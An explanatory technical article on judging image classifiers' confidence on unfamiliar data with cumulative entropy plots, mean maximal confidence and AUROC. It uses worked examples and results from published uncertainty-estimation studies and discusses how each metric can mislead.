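# Measuring a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar data: cumulative entropy plots, mean maximal confidence and AUROC

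## What does it mean for a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar data?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A common teaching example uses MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, where the classes are the digits 0 to 9. Most classifiers today are neural networks that output both the chosen class and a probability for every class on the list. If a network that reads medical scans gives its diagnosis a probability of only 0.55, for example, the hospital can send the scan to a doctor.

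Some inputs belong to none of the classes a classifier can choose from. A digit classifier will assign a photograph of a frog to one of the ten digits, and only a low probability would indicate a problem. Researchers test whether the probability is low in such cases, and commonly report the results as a curve of the classifier's entropy, a pair of average confidences, and the AUROC, which measures how well the probabilities separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

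### From raw outputs to probabilities

The last layer of a network produces K raw outputs, one per class, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each output z(k) and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Exponentials are positive, and dividing each one by their total makes the results sum to one. The K resulting probabilities form the predictive distribution for that input. For three classes with raw outputs 4, 1 and 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, and the probabilities are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045.

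Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between a network's raw outputs. Fuchs and Kalinke (2025), in *Robust Partial-Label Learning by Leveraging Class Activation Values*, point out that outputs of 7, 4 and 4 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 1, although every output is higher by 3. They treat the overall level of the outputs, which softmax discards, as a measure of how much evidence the network has found, and their classifier keeps it.

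When a digit classifier is shown a letter, its ten probabilities must still sum to one, and none of them stands for "not a digit", so all of the probability goes to digits. The closest it can get to rejecting the image is to give each digit a probability of 0.1. Ordinary training doesn't teach it to do this, since every training image was a digit with a correct label. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explain that the exponential also makes uniform predictions uncommon, because a small increase in one raw output can change the distribution a great deal. Their digit classifier gave its top class an average probability of 92% on notMNIST, a collection of letters in various typefaces, and 91% on images of random Gaussian noise.

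A digit classifier can reasonably be confident about some letters because they look like digits. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several digit networks and found that their predictions agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Confidence on random noise can't be justified this way, because noise doesn't resemble any digit.

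Geometry also gives a reason to expect high confidence on strange inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and acts on each as a linear function plus a constant. An input that keeps being scaled up eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on the gaps between the raw outputs keep growing. In the three-class example, a gap of 3 between the top output and the others gives a probability of 0.91, a gap of 6 gives 0.995, and the limit is 1. Hein and colleagues prove that the top probability approaches 1 in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network.

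Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but the effect already appears at small scaling factors. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, Hein and colleagues had to multiply images of uniform noise by a median factor of only 1.5 to reach 99.9% confidence. After they returned the scaled images to the valid pixel range, 98.7% of them still got a confidence above 95%. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to the training examples, approach a uniform prediction far from the data, so the problem comes from the architecture rather than from classification itself.

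### Confidence, entropy, temperature and calibration

Confidence is the largest probability in the predictive distribution, which is 0.91 in the example above. With K classes, it lies between 1/K and 1, so the minimum for ten digits is 0.1.

Predictive entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H = −[p(1) ln p(1) + … + p(K) ln p(K)]

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes have the same probability. For ten classes the maximum is ln 10, about 2.303. The distribution 0.91, 0.045, 0.045 has an entropy of about 0.37, while the maximum for three classes is ln 3, about 1.10.

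Like many papers, *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (2025) uses both entropy and maximal confidence, so a flat distribution and a low peak each count as uncertainty. It treats these as two separate notions, and predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. Suppose a digit classifier gives one class a probability of 0.91. If the remaining 0.09 all falls on one other digit, the entropy is 0.30. If it is spread evenly over the other nine digits, the entropy is 0.50. The difference may matter little over a whole dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score equal to ln K minus the entropy, and its results correlated highly with those from confidence.

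Temperature scaling divides all the raw outputs by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With T = 3, the outputs 4, 1 and 1 become 1.33, 0.33 and 0.33, the confidence drops from 0.91 to 0.58, and the entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.98. With T = 0.5, the confidence rises from 0.91 to 0.995. The order of the classes stays the same, and so does the accuracy. Changing T can therefore make a classifier look more or less cautious on every input, even though the network has learned nothing new.

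A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it labels 100 test images with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 of the labels should be correct; if only 70 are, the classifier is overconfident. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. For example, a classifier that always gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of each digit, because it is right a tenth of the time, but it is useless for telling the digits apart.

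A digit classifier is never right about a letter, because no digit is the correct label, but its confidence cannot go below 0.1. Calibration therefore counts even a prediction that gives all ten digits equal probability as overconfident, so grading predictions on unfamiliar data requires a different standard.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A classifier's low confidence can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data of the right kind would reduce it.

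Kristiadi, Däubener and Fischer (2019), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Compound Density Networks*, separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty with two toy problems in which a network must recover the curve y = x³. In the first, the network sees 20 noisy points between −4 and 4 and must predict from −6 to 6. A good model should be unsure outside the range of those points because it has seen no data there, which is epistemic uncertainty. In the second, there are 100 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 15 to the left of zero and 3 to the right. The extra spread on the left is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove.

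Separating the two in a classifier requires several predictive distributions for the same input. These can come from an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points, or from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with a random selection of its units switched off each time. Both methods average the distributions to get the final prediction, and the predictive entropy is the entropy of that average, as in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in image-recognition networks.

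*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) gives the usual decomposition. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged distribution, and the aleatoric part is the average of the individual entropies. Subtracting the aleatoric part from the total leaves the epistemic part, also known as the mutual information, which measures how much the individual predictions disagree.

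If two networks each assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to two classes, their average is also 0.5 and 0.5. The total uncertainty is ln 2, or about 0.69, and all of it is aleatoric. If one network instead gives 1 and 0 while the other gives 0 and 1, the average and the total uncertainty are the same, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic. For networks trained on digits, a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 should resemble the first case, and a letter should resemble the second, since it is not a badly written digit. Cumulative entropy plots, average confidences and the most common form of the AUROC are all computed from the averaged distribution, so they cannot distinguish the two cases.

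### The standard test

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, and in practice are nearly always the held-out test set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source, and in most of these experiments they don't belong to any class the classifier was trained on. For a network trained on MNIST, the 10,000 test digits are ID and the notMNIST letters are OOD.

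To run the test, one trains a classifier on one dataset, runs it on that dataset's test set and on another dataset in the same image format, and compares the two sets of predictions. Normally the classifier sees no OOD data in training. Kristiadi and colleagues included one method that does, the Dirichlet prior network, which learned from images of clothing as examples of unfamiliar data. They called the comparison with it unfair for that reason.

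Unfamiliar data can come from the same dataset as the training data if some classes are held out. In *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Louizos and Welling (2017) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained on airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and used the other five classes as unfamiliar data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did much the same with the larger ImageNet collection, training on dogs and testing on everything else.

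OOD data can resemble the training data closely (near OOD) or hardly at all (far OOD), and this greatly affects a classifier's confidence. The ordinarily trained MNIST network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.991 on test digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters (near OOD), 0.654 on pictures of clothing, and 0.492 on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs (far OOD). Text shows the same pattern. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, and its average confidence was 93% on weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, and 81% on tweets.

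Kristiadi and colleagues want a classifier to be confident on inputs like those in training and uncertain on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Ideally, a digit classifier shown a letter would have an entropy of 2.303, the maximum for ten classes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe the aim as checking whether a network "knows what it knows". They also admit that nobody has the true probabilities for a letter under digit labels, so the near-uniform target is researchers' expectation and is open to argument. The test is demanding only because one classifier has to be confident on familiar inputs and uncertain on OOD inputs at the same setting. Either goal is easy to meet alone, since a very high temperature makes every prediction nearly uniform and a temperature close to zero makes nearly every prediction certain.

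### How the three summaries came into use

AUROC was the first of these measures to be used for this problem, by Hendrycks and Gimpel in 2016, with confidence as the score. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input, with ties counting as one half. Their digit classifier reached an AUROC of 85% against the notMNIST letters, where guessing would give 50%. They also reported the average confidence on the OOD data, as a warning that the probabilities are misleading when taken at face value.

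Later that year, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues plotted histograms of predictive entropy separately for digits and letters. With Monte Carlo dropout, a cluster of letters had entropy near zero, which an average could have hidden. Louizos and Welling repeated the experiment in 2017 but replaced the histogram with a cumulative entropy plot, which they thought was more informative. Its curve shows, for each entropy value, the fraction of inputs at or below it. On their plot for letters, a network trained with only weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had a median entropy of almost zero.

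Hein and colleagues named the average confidence over a dataset mean maximal confidence (MMC) and reported it alongside AUROC. Kristiadi and colleagues then used all three summaries in one experiment in 2019, plotting entropy curves for MNIST and notMNIST and tabulating AUROC and the MMC on each dataset (MMC-in and MMC-out). Their model, the compound density network, scored 0.978 for MMC-in, 0.430 for MMC-out and 0.993 for AUROC.

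Researchers still use this test, although MNIST is now a very old and very easy dataset. Fuchs and Kalinke used it in 2025 for classifiers that learn from ambiguous labels, where each training image has several candidate labels and only one is right. They trained on MNIST, compared the entropy curves for MNIST and notMNIST, which contains letters, and measured the area between the curves on a scale where 1 is ideal. Their best ensemble reached 0.56. Two of the nineteen methods scored below zero, one of them at −0.77, so their predictions were on the whole more certain for letters than for digits.

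*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) also pairs MNIST with notMNIST and three other image collections, and reports AUROC. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), the training images show clothing and the unfamiliar images show Japanese characters. That paper also applies the same procedure to hospital records, training a network to predict deaths among intensive-care patients and using newborns' records as the unfamiliar data.

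## How is a cumulative entropy plot made and read?

A cumulative entropy plot shows what fraction of a classifier's predictions fall at or below each level of predictive entropy. It requires only the predictive distributions, not labels, so it can be drawn for letters as well as digits. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) describes predictive entropy as a useful baseline for detecting OOD data.

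### Building the curve

To draw the curve for a set of n inputs:

1. Run the classifier on every input and compute the entropy of each predictive distribution.
2. Sort the n entropies from lowest to highest.
3. For each entropy value h, plot F(h), the number of inputs with entropy at or below h, divided by n.

The result is a staircase that rises by 1/n at each prediction and reaches 1 at or before ln K, the highest possible entropy. With 10,000 images, the steps are too small to see, and the standard error of F(h) is at most half a percentage point.

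As an example, take a digit classifier and show it four test digits (ID) and four letters (OOD). Suppose that in every prediction the probability outside the top class falls evenly on the other nine digits. The confidence c then determines the entropy:

H = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln[(1 − c)/9]

The table lists the eight predictions in order of entropy, with the height that each curve reaches at that point.

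| Height of the curve | Digit: confidence | Digit: entropy | Letter: confidence | Letter: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 1.27 |
| 3/4 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.20 | 2.26 |

Three of the four digits have an entropy of 1 or less, so F(1) is 3/4 for the digits. Only one of the four letters does, so F(1) is 1/4 for the letters. The median is the entropy at which a curve reaches one half. The digit curve stays at one half from 0.31 to 0.54, so by the usual convention its median is the midpoint, 0.43. The median for the letters is 1.63, midway between 1.27 and 1.99.

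### Mean entropy as an area

The mean entropy is 0.62 for the digits and 1.43 for the letters. It also appears on the plot, as the area above the curve between 0 and ln K:

mean entropy = ∫ [1 − F(h)] dh, from h = 0 to h = ln K

The area above the curve equals the mean entropy because the region can be filled with one horizontal bar per prediction. Each bar starts at the vertical axis, is as long as the prediction's entropy, and is 1/n tall, where n is the number of predictions. When the bars are stacked with the shortest at the bottom, their right-hand ends trace the curve. Their total area is the sum of the entropies divided by n.

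The plot is ln K wide and 1 tall, so the area below the curve is ln K minus the mean entropy. That gives 1.68 for the digits and 0.87 for the letters. The area between the two curves is the difference between the means, 0.81. Dividing by ln 10 gives 0.35. The result would be 1 only if the classifier were completely certain about every digit and made a uniform prediction for every letter. Fuchs and Kalinke's score for the area between the curves is this kind of quantity.

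Uppal, Boomsma and colleagues (2023) also judged curves by area in *Implicit Variational Inference for High-Dimensional Posteriors*. They trained networks on MNIST, plotted the entropy curves for unfamiliar images, and rated a method as better if the area between its curve and a dashed reference line was smaller. If the reference is a classifier that always predicts uniformly, that area is ln 10 minus the mean entropy, so ranking methods by area is the same as ranking them by mean entropy, whatever the shapes of their curves.

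The shape of the curve can matter a great deal. *Know Where To Drop Your Weights* (2020) gives only averages for a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. In one setting the mean entropy was 0.177 on CIFAR-10 and 0.747 on SVHN. The SVHN mean is only about a third of the maximum for ten classes, ln 10, although the paper describes the network's output on OOD inputs as approximately uniform. A network could have this mean if it was moderately unsure about every house number, or if it gave uniform predictions for about a third of them and was certain about the rest. The first network's curve would stay at 0 and then jump to 1 at 0.747. The second network's curve would jump to about two thirds at an entropy of 0 and stay there until ln 10. The second network would be much more dangerous to rely on because it would be certain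 about most of the house numbers.

### Comparing two curves

A curve near the upper left of the plot rises early because most predictions have low entropy, so the classifier is confident. A curve near the lower right stays low until close to ln K because most predictions are nearly uniform. If a classifier is always certain, its curve jumps to 1 at an entropy of 0, and if it always predicts a uniform distribution, its curve stays at 0 until ln K.

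The better position for a curve depends on the data. On MNIST test digits, one of the classes is correct and a good classifier can usually tell which, so its curve should be near the upper left. On notMNIST letters, every class is wrong, so the curve should be near the lower right. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore drew the MNIST and notMNIST curves in separate panels and judged them by opposite criteria.

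The ideal is less extreme for ID data than for OOD data. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) says that ideally many ID examples have low entropy, so some can have high entropy. Some handwritten digits are ambiguous, for example, and a good classifier should be unsure about them. If a classifier makes mistakes, an ID curve that reached 1 immediately would suggest that it is overconfident.

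In the example, the letter curve is never above the digit curve, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. Whatever entropy one chooses as the limit for a "confident" prediction, the share of confident predictions is no higher for letters than for digits. The mean entropy and every percentile, including the median, are at least as high for letters. A single letter can still have a lower entropy than some digits. The letter with a confidence of 0.97 has an entropy of 0.20, which is lower than that of three of the four digits. The ROC curve, which one can derive from the same two entropy curves, shows how well a threshold separates the two groups.

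If classifier A's curve is below classifier B's everywhere, A gives fewer confident answers on the same letters at any threshold. If the curves cross, the better classifier depends on the threshold. Suppose that A's entropies on four letters are 0.05, 2.20, 2.25 and 2.30, and B's are 1.20, 1.30, 1.40 and 1.50. A has the higher mean, 1.70 against 1.35, and three of its predictions are almost uniform. But if a person checks every prediction with an entropy above 1, they check all four of B's predictions and miss the letter that A labels as a digit with near certainty. With a threshold of 1.6, A would be the better choice, because the person would still check three of its predictions but none of B's.

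### Louizos and Welling's experiments

Louizos and Welling used the plot in 2017 to compare six ways of training LeNet, a small network design for recognising images. Three of the six produce Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each. To make a prediction, such a network draws its weights at random many times (100 here) and averages the resulting predictions. Training starts from a prior, an assumption about which weights are plausible before any data is considered.

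| Method | How it works | Test error, MNIST | Test error, five CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | One network with fixed weights | 0.6% | 24% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network, with random units off in each run | 0.5% | 16% |
| Deep ensemble | Ten networks for MNIST, five for CIFAR-10 | 0.7% | 21% |
| Independent Gaussians, Gaussian prior | Bayesian, each weight varies separately | 0.9% | 22% |
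| Independent Gaussians, log-uniform prior | Bayesian, with a prior that leads to pruning | 0.9% | 23% |
| Multiplicative normalizing flows | Bayesian, weights can vary together in complex ways | 0.7% | 16% |

The first experiment trained networks on MNIST digits and plotted the entropies of their predictions for notMNIST letters. Normalizing flows, the paper's own method, did best, with the smallest share of low-entropy predictions overall. Dropout was in the middle. The network with weight decay was the most overconfident, with a median entropy of almost zero. Accuracy on digits was a poor guide to behaviour on letters, since this network misclassified only 0.6% of the test digits, fewer than the normalizing flows did.

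The network with the log-uniform prior was also overconfident. Louizos and Welling suspected pruning was the cause. Training had removed 62% of the weights in the first layer and more than 93% in each of the other three. With so few weights left to vary, random draws of the weights would produce similar predictions, and averaging them would add little uncertainty.

They expected that tuning the dropout rate would have a similar effect. Randomly switching a unit on and off has variance π(1 − π), where π is the probability that the unit stays on. This variance is largest at π = 0.5, the setting they used, so any other rate would make the predictions vary less and the network more confident. The position of a dropout curve therefore depends partly on the dropout rate the experimenter chooses.

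This may help explain why Louizos and Welling could not reproduce a result from the 2016 experiment that introduced deep ensembles, in which ensembles were clearly more uncertain than dropout about the notMNIST letters. The 2016 networks were fully connected, whereas Louizos and Welling used LeNet, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They suggested that ensembles are sensitive to settings such as the number of networks and the strength of adversarial training, in which networks also learn from slightly altered images chosen to mislead them. They thought ensembles would need more tuning to beat dropout on LeNet. The dropout rates also differed, at 0.1 for the 2016 digit networks and 0.5 for Louizos and Welling's. By their own argument, the lower rate would make dropout look more confident.

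In the second experiment, Louizos and Welling used a larger LeNet and hid five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes during training. Weight decay was again the most overconfident on the hidden classes. This time the ensemble and dropout had similar curves, although the ensemble made more errors on the five familiar classes. The Bayesian networks also had similar curves to one another, including the one with the log-uniform prior that had done badly on letters, so Louizos and Welling needed test error as well as the curves to judge that the normalizing flows offered the best trade-off. The flows had a test error of 16%, against 22% and 23% for the other Bayesian networks.

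### Histograms and density plots

Louizos and Welling found the cumulative curve more informative than the 2016 histograms but did not explain how. They read its height at a low entropy as the probability of a high-confidence prediction, which on OOD data is the probability of a serious mistake. Getting this probability from a histogram would require adding up several bars.

A histogram also depends on the width of its bins. In the example, the first bar contains two of the four digits (0.08 and 0.31) if the bins are 0.5 wide, but three if they are 0.6 wide. A cumulative curve has no bins, and curves for six methods fit on one set of axes, where six overlapping histograms would be hard to tell apart.

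Density plots replace the bars with a smooth line, but they require choosing how much to smooth. Smoothing also spreads some of the density below 0 and above ln K, outside the possible range of entropy. Violin plots draw the density symmetrically about a vertical line and can mark the median and quartiles. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) uses violin plots for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene.

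Histograms and density plots show clusters more clearly than cumulative plots do. If a classifier is certain about some letters and very unsure about the rest, a histogram has two peaks with a gap between them. On a cumulative plot, the same pattern appears as two steep stretches joined by a flat one.

### What the plot leaves out

Louizos and Welling plotted entropy curves only for the unfamiliar data, as did Uppal and colleagues. Such a plot doesn't show whether a method is uncertain only about unfamiliar data or about everything. For example, the Dirichlet prior network tested by Kristiadi and colleagues was one of the most uncertain methods on the notMNIST letters, but its confidence and accuracy on the MNIST digits were also low compared with the other methods.

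In *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem in larger networks trained on CIFAR-10. Dropout and a simple Bayesian method called Bayes by Backprop were underconfident even on CIFAR-10 test images. Nguyen and colleagues thought this underconfidence could explain both methods' high uncertainty on OOD images, and that the networks had probably learned too little from the training data. The Bayes by Backprop network classified only 65% of the test images correctly, compared with 78% for their own method.

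Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, produced the effect deliberately by training Bayesian networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of a parameter that controls how closely the weights must stay to the prior. With a very small value, the network was confident on CIFAR-10 and had widely spread entropies on SVHN. As they raised the value, entropies rose on both datasets. When it was too large, the network learned little beyond the prior, and its entropies on both datasets were concentrated in a narrow range of high values. This network would have looked the best of all if judged only by its SVHN curve.

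A classifier can have low confidence on familiar data and still distinguish it from unfamiliar data. In one experiment in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020), a Bayesian network was underconfident but still detected unfamiliar data well. This can happen when the entropies are too high on familiar data but even higher on unfamiliar data. Plotting the curves for both datasets together would show this difference.

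Even with both curves, the plot doesn't show whether the predictions are right. A classifier that answers "7" with complete certainty for every image has an ID curve in the far upper left, although it misclassifies about nine in ten images. Kristiadi and colleagues printed each method's test accuracy next to its name so that readers could take it into account.

Sorting the entropies also discards which input each one came from. Two classifiers can have the same curve for notMNIST even if one is confident about letters that resemble digits, such as I, and the other is confident about letters that do not. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at the images with the lowest entropies.

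Near-certain predictions on unfamiliar data are the most dangerous and the hardest to see on the plot. With ten classes, a prediction with a confidence of 0.99 or more has an entropy of at most 0.08, so these predictions all fall in the leftmost 3.4% of the plot. Suppose that one classifier is this confident about 10 letters in 10,000, and another about 100. The second makes ten times as many near-certain mistakes, but the two curves differ by less than 1% of the plot's height in that strip. ID data often fall in the same strip. In the street-scene study, before any training on OOD data, the median entropy for road pixels was 0.02, and three quarters of them were at or below 0.04. An enlarged view of the strip, a logarithmic entropy axis or a short table of F(h) at a few small values of h would make such small differences easier to see.

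### Different numbers of classes

The maximum entropy for K classes is ln K, which is 1.61 for five classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. In Louizos and Welling's CIFAR-10 experiment, the networks had only five classes, so a uniform prediction had an entropy of 1.61. In their MNIST plot, with ten classes, the same value would be only 70% of the maximum. Dividing each entropy by ln K puts curves for different numbers of classes on the same scale from 0 to 1. ID and OOD curves from the same classifier do not need this because they share the same K.

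Even after rescaling, curves for very different numbers of classes are only roughly comparable, because rescaling lines up the two ends of the range but not the values in between. A classifier that is split evenly between two classes has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, however many other classes there are. Rescaling turns this into 0.30 with ten classes and 0.10 with a thousand, even though the classifier is equally undecided in both cases.

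The units also need checking, because some papers use logarithms to base 2, which makes every entropy 1.44 times as large as with natural logarithms. *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) uses base 2 and also divides the entropy by the number of classes. On that scale, a uniform prediction scores 0.33 with ten classes and 0.07 with a hundred, so a low number can still mean complete uncertainty.

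## What does mean maximal confidence show, and what does it hide?

Mean maximal confidence (MMC) reduces a classifier's behaviour on a whole dataset to one number, the average of its confidences:

MMC = [c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n)] / n

Here c(i) is the confidence on input i. In the example of the four digits and four letters, the confidences on the digits were 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, so MMC-in is 0.86. The confidences on the letters were 0.97, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20, so MMC-out is 0.5675.

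Like confidence itself, the MMC can't be below 1/K. This floor is 0.10 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred, so comparing values across tasks is misleading. Hein and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. On the SVHN house numbers, the first had an MMC-out of 0.800 and the second 0.570. The second network's MMC-out is 57 times its floor and the first's only eight times, even though the lower value makes the second look more cautious.

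Rescaling the MMC so that the floor becomes 0 and certainty stays at 1 changes these values to 0.78 and 0.57. As with entropy, rescaling aligns only the ends of the range, so a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.44 with ten classes and 0.49 with a hundred. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and a classifier should be less confident on a harder task, even when the data is familiar.

### MMC-in and accuracy

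A calibrated classifier's MMC-in equals its accuracy, so MMC-in minus accuracy is a classifier's average overconfidence. The CIFAR-10 network had an MMC-in of 0.949 and an accuracy of 0.911 (a test error of 8.87%), so it was overconfident by 3.8 percentage points. The CIFAR-100 network was less confident, with an MMC-in of 0.751, but its accuracy was only 0.680 (a test error of 31.97%), so its overconfidence was larger, at 7.1 points.

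This gap also sets a minimum for the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes as the most common measure of calibration in deep learning. To compute the ECE, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these differences, with each bin weighted by its share w(b) of the predictions:

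|MMC-in − accuracy| = |Σ w(b) [conf(b) − acc(b)]| ≤ Σ w(b) |conf(b) − acc(b)| = ECE

Overconfident and underconfident bins cancel in the gap between MMC-in and accuracy, but add up in the ECE. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on half of its inputs and gets 80% of them right, and a confidence of 0.6 on the other half and gets 70% right. Its MMC-in and accuracy are both 0.75, so the gap is zero, but the ECE is 0.10. A large gap therefore proves that a classifier is miscalibrated, but a classifier with a small gap may be miscalibrated too.

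The gap between mean maximal confidence and accuracy can be very close to the ECE. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) reported an MMC-in of 82.96% and an accuracy of 76.97% for an ordinary CIFAR-100 network. The gap was 5.99 points and the ECE was 6.08, so nearly all the miscalibration was overconfidence.

A higher MMC-in is better only up to the classifier's accuracy, but Tang, Du and colleagues count higher values as better without that limit. On ImageNet, their training method raised MMC-in from 79.70% to 88.93% while accuracy fell from 76.13% to 73.57%, so average overconfidence grew from 3.6 points to 15.4. They report an ECE of only 2.71 points for this network, which is impossible under the usual definition if it was computed from the same predictions.

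The gap can also be negative. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image models tend to be underconfident on ImageNet, unlike the models in earlier studies. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094. By the inequality above, its MMC-in was at least 0.768, and exactly 0.768 if the model was underconfident in every bin.

### MMC-out has no such check

A digit classifier's accuracy on letters is always zero, so the gap between MMC-out and accuracy is just MMC-out and adds no information.

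Researchers usually take 1/K as the ideal MMC-out, but that is too low when the test set includes letters that look like digits. In the *Supplement to “Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions”*, Hein and colleagues give a handwritten "o" and "i" as examples. Suppose these two letters make up 2/26 of a test set and deserve full confidence, while the other letters deserve 0.1. The ideal MMC-out would then be about 0.17.

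Hein and colleagues also looked at the letters a, b, c and d, which generally do not look exactly like digits. Their ordinarily trained digit network was 100% confident about some of them, but they considered these predictions justified because the letters were badly or unusually written and resembled digits. The same network was up to 99.6% confident about grey photographs that had nothing to do with digits. Both kinds of prediction raise MMC-out by about the same amount, so you have to look at the images to tell them apart.

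### What the average conceals

Suppose one digit classifier has a confidence of 0.55 on every letter, and another has a confidence of 0.10 on half the letters and 1.00 on the other half. Both have an MMC-out of 0.55. If a person checks every prediction with a confidence below 0.9, they will catch all of the first classifier's mistakes but only half of the second's.

The MMC does limit how many predictions can be very confident. If a share s of the inputs have a confidence of at least t, and all the others have at least 1/K, then the MMC is at least s·t + (1 − s)/K. Rearranging gives:

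s ≤ (MMC − 1/K) / (t − 1/K)

With ten classes and an MMC-out of 0.55, up to 51% of the predictions could have a confidence of 0.99 or more. The limit is much more useful when the MMC-out is close to its minimum of 0.1. At 0.101, for example, at most about 0.1% of the predictions can be that confident. But in a set of 10,000 images, that could still mean about ten near-certain mistakes. Hein and colleagues therefore also published histograms of the confidences, which they say give a more detailed picture than the averages.

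The MMC also ignores how a classifier divides the rest of the probability, which can change the entropy a great deal. If a digit classifier has a confidence of 0.5, its entropy is 0.69 when one other digit gets the remaining 0.5, and 1.79 when the other nine digits share it equally. The same calculation gives the range for other confidences with ten classes:

| Confidence | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy |
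|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.79 |
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 2.26 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Confidence and entropy nearly determine each other when a prediction is close to certain or close to uniform, but they are only loosely related in between. For example, a classifier that is split evenly between two digits has a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. One that gives 0.6 to one digit and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine has a higher confidence, but also a higher entropy of 1.55. The two measures therefore disagree about which prediction is more uncertain.

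A dataset's MMC sets a lower and an upper limit on its mean entropy. No probability in a prediction is larger than the confidence c, so the entropy is at least −ln c, and averaging over the inputs gives a mean entropy of at least −ln(MMC). The highest possible entropy is a concave function of confidence, so the mean entropy can't exceed that function's value at the MMC. For the four letters, with an MMC-out of 0.5675, these limits are 0.57 and 1.63. Their mean entropy was 1.43, close to the upper limit because the remaining probability in each prediction is evenly spread in this example.

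### Lowering MMC-out without learning anything

A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence that isn't already at the floor. With a temperature of 2, the eight predictions in the example become:

| | Confidences at temperature 1 | MMC | Confidences at temperature 2 | MMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.77, 0.59, 0.50, 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Letters | 0.97, 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.65, 0.34, 0.21, 0.14 | 0.34 |

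MMC-out has improved from 0.57 to 0.34, although the network is the same and the eight inputs are in the same order of confidence. But MMC-in has also fallen, from 0.86 to 0.54. If the classifier labels all four digits correctly, its underconfidence has grown from 14 points to 46. Subtracting MMC-out from MMC-in doesn't solve the problem, because the difference also changes with temperature, here from 0.29 to 0.20.

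Any report of a low MMC-out should therefore also give the same classifier's MMC-in and accuracy at the same temperature. MMC-in shows whether the classifier is unsure about familiar data too, and accuracy shows whether its confidence on familiar data is justified.

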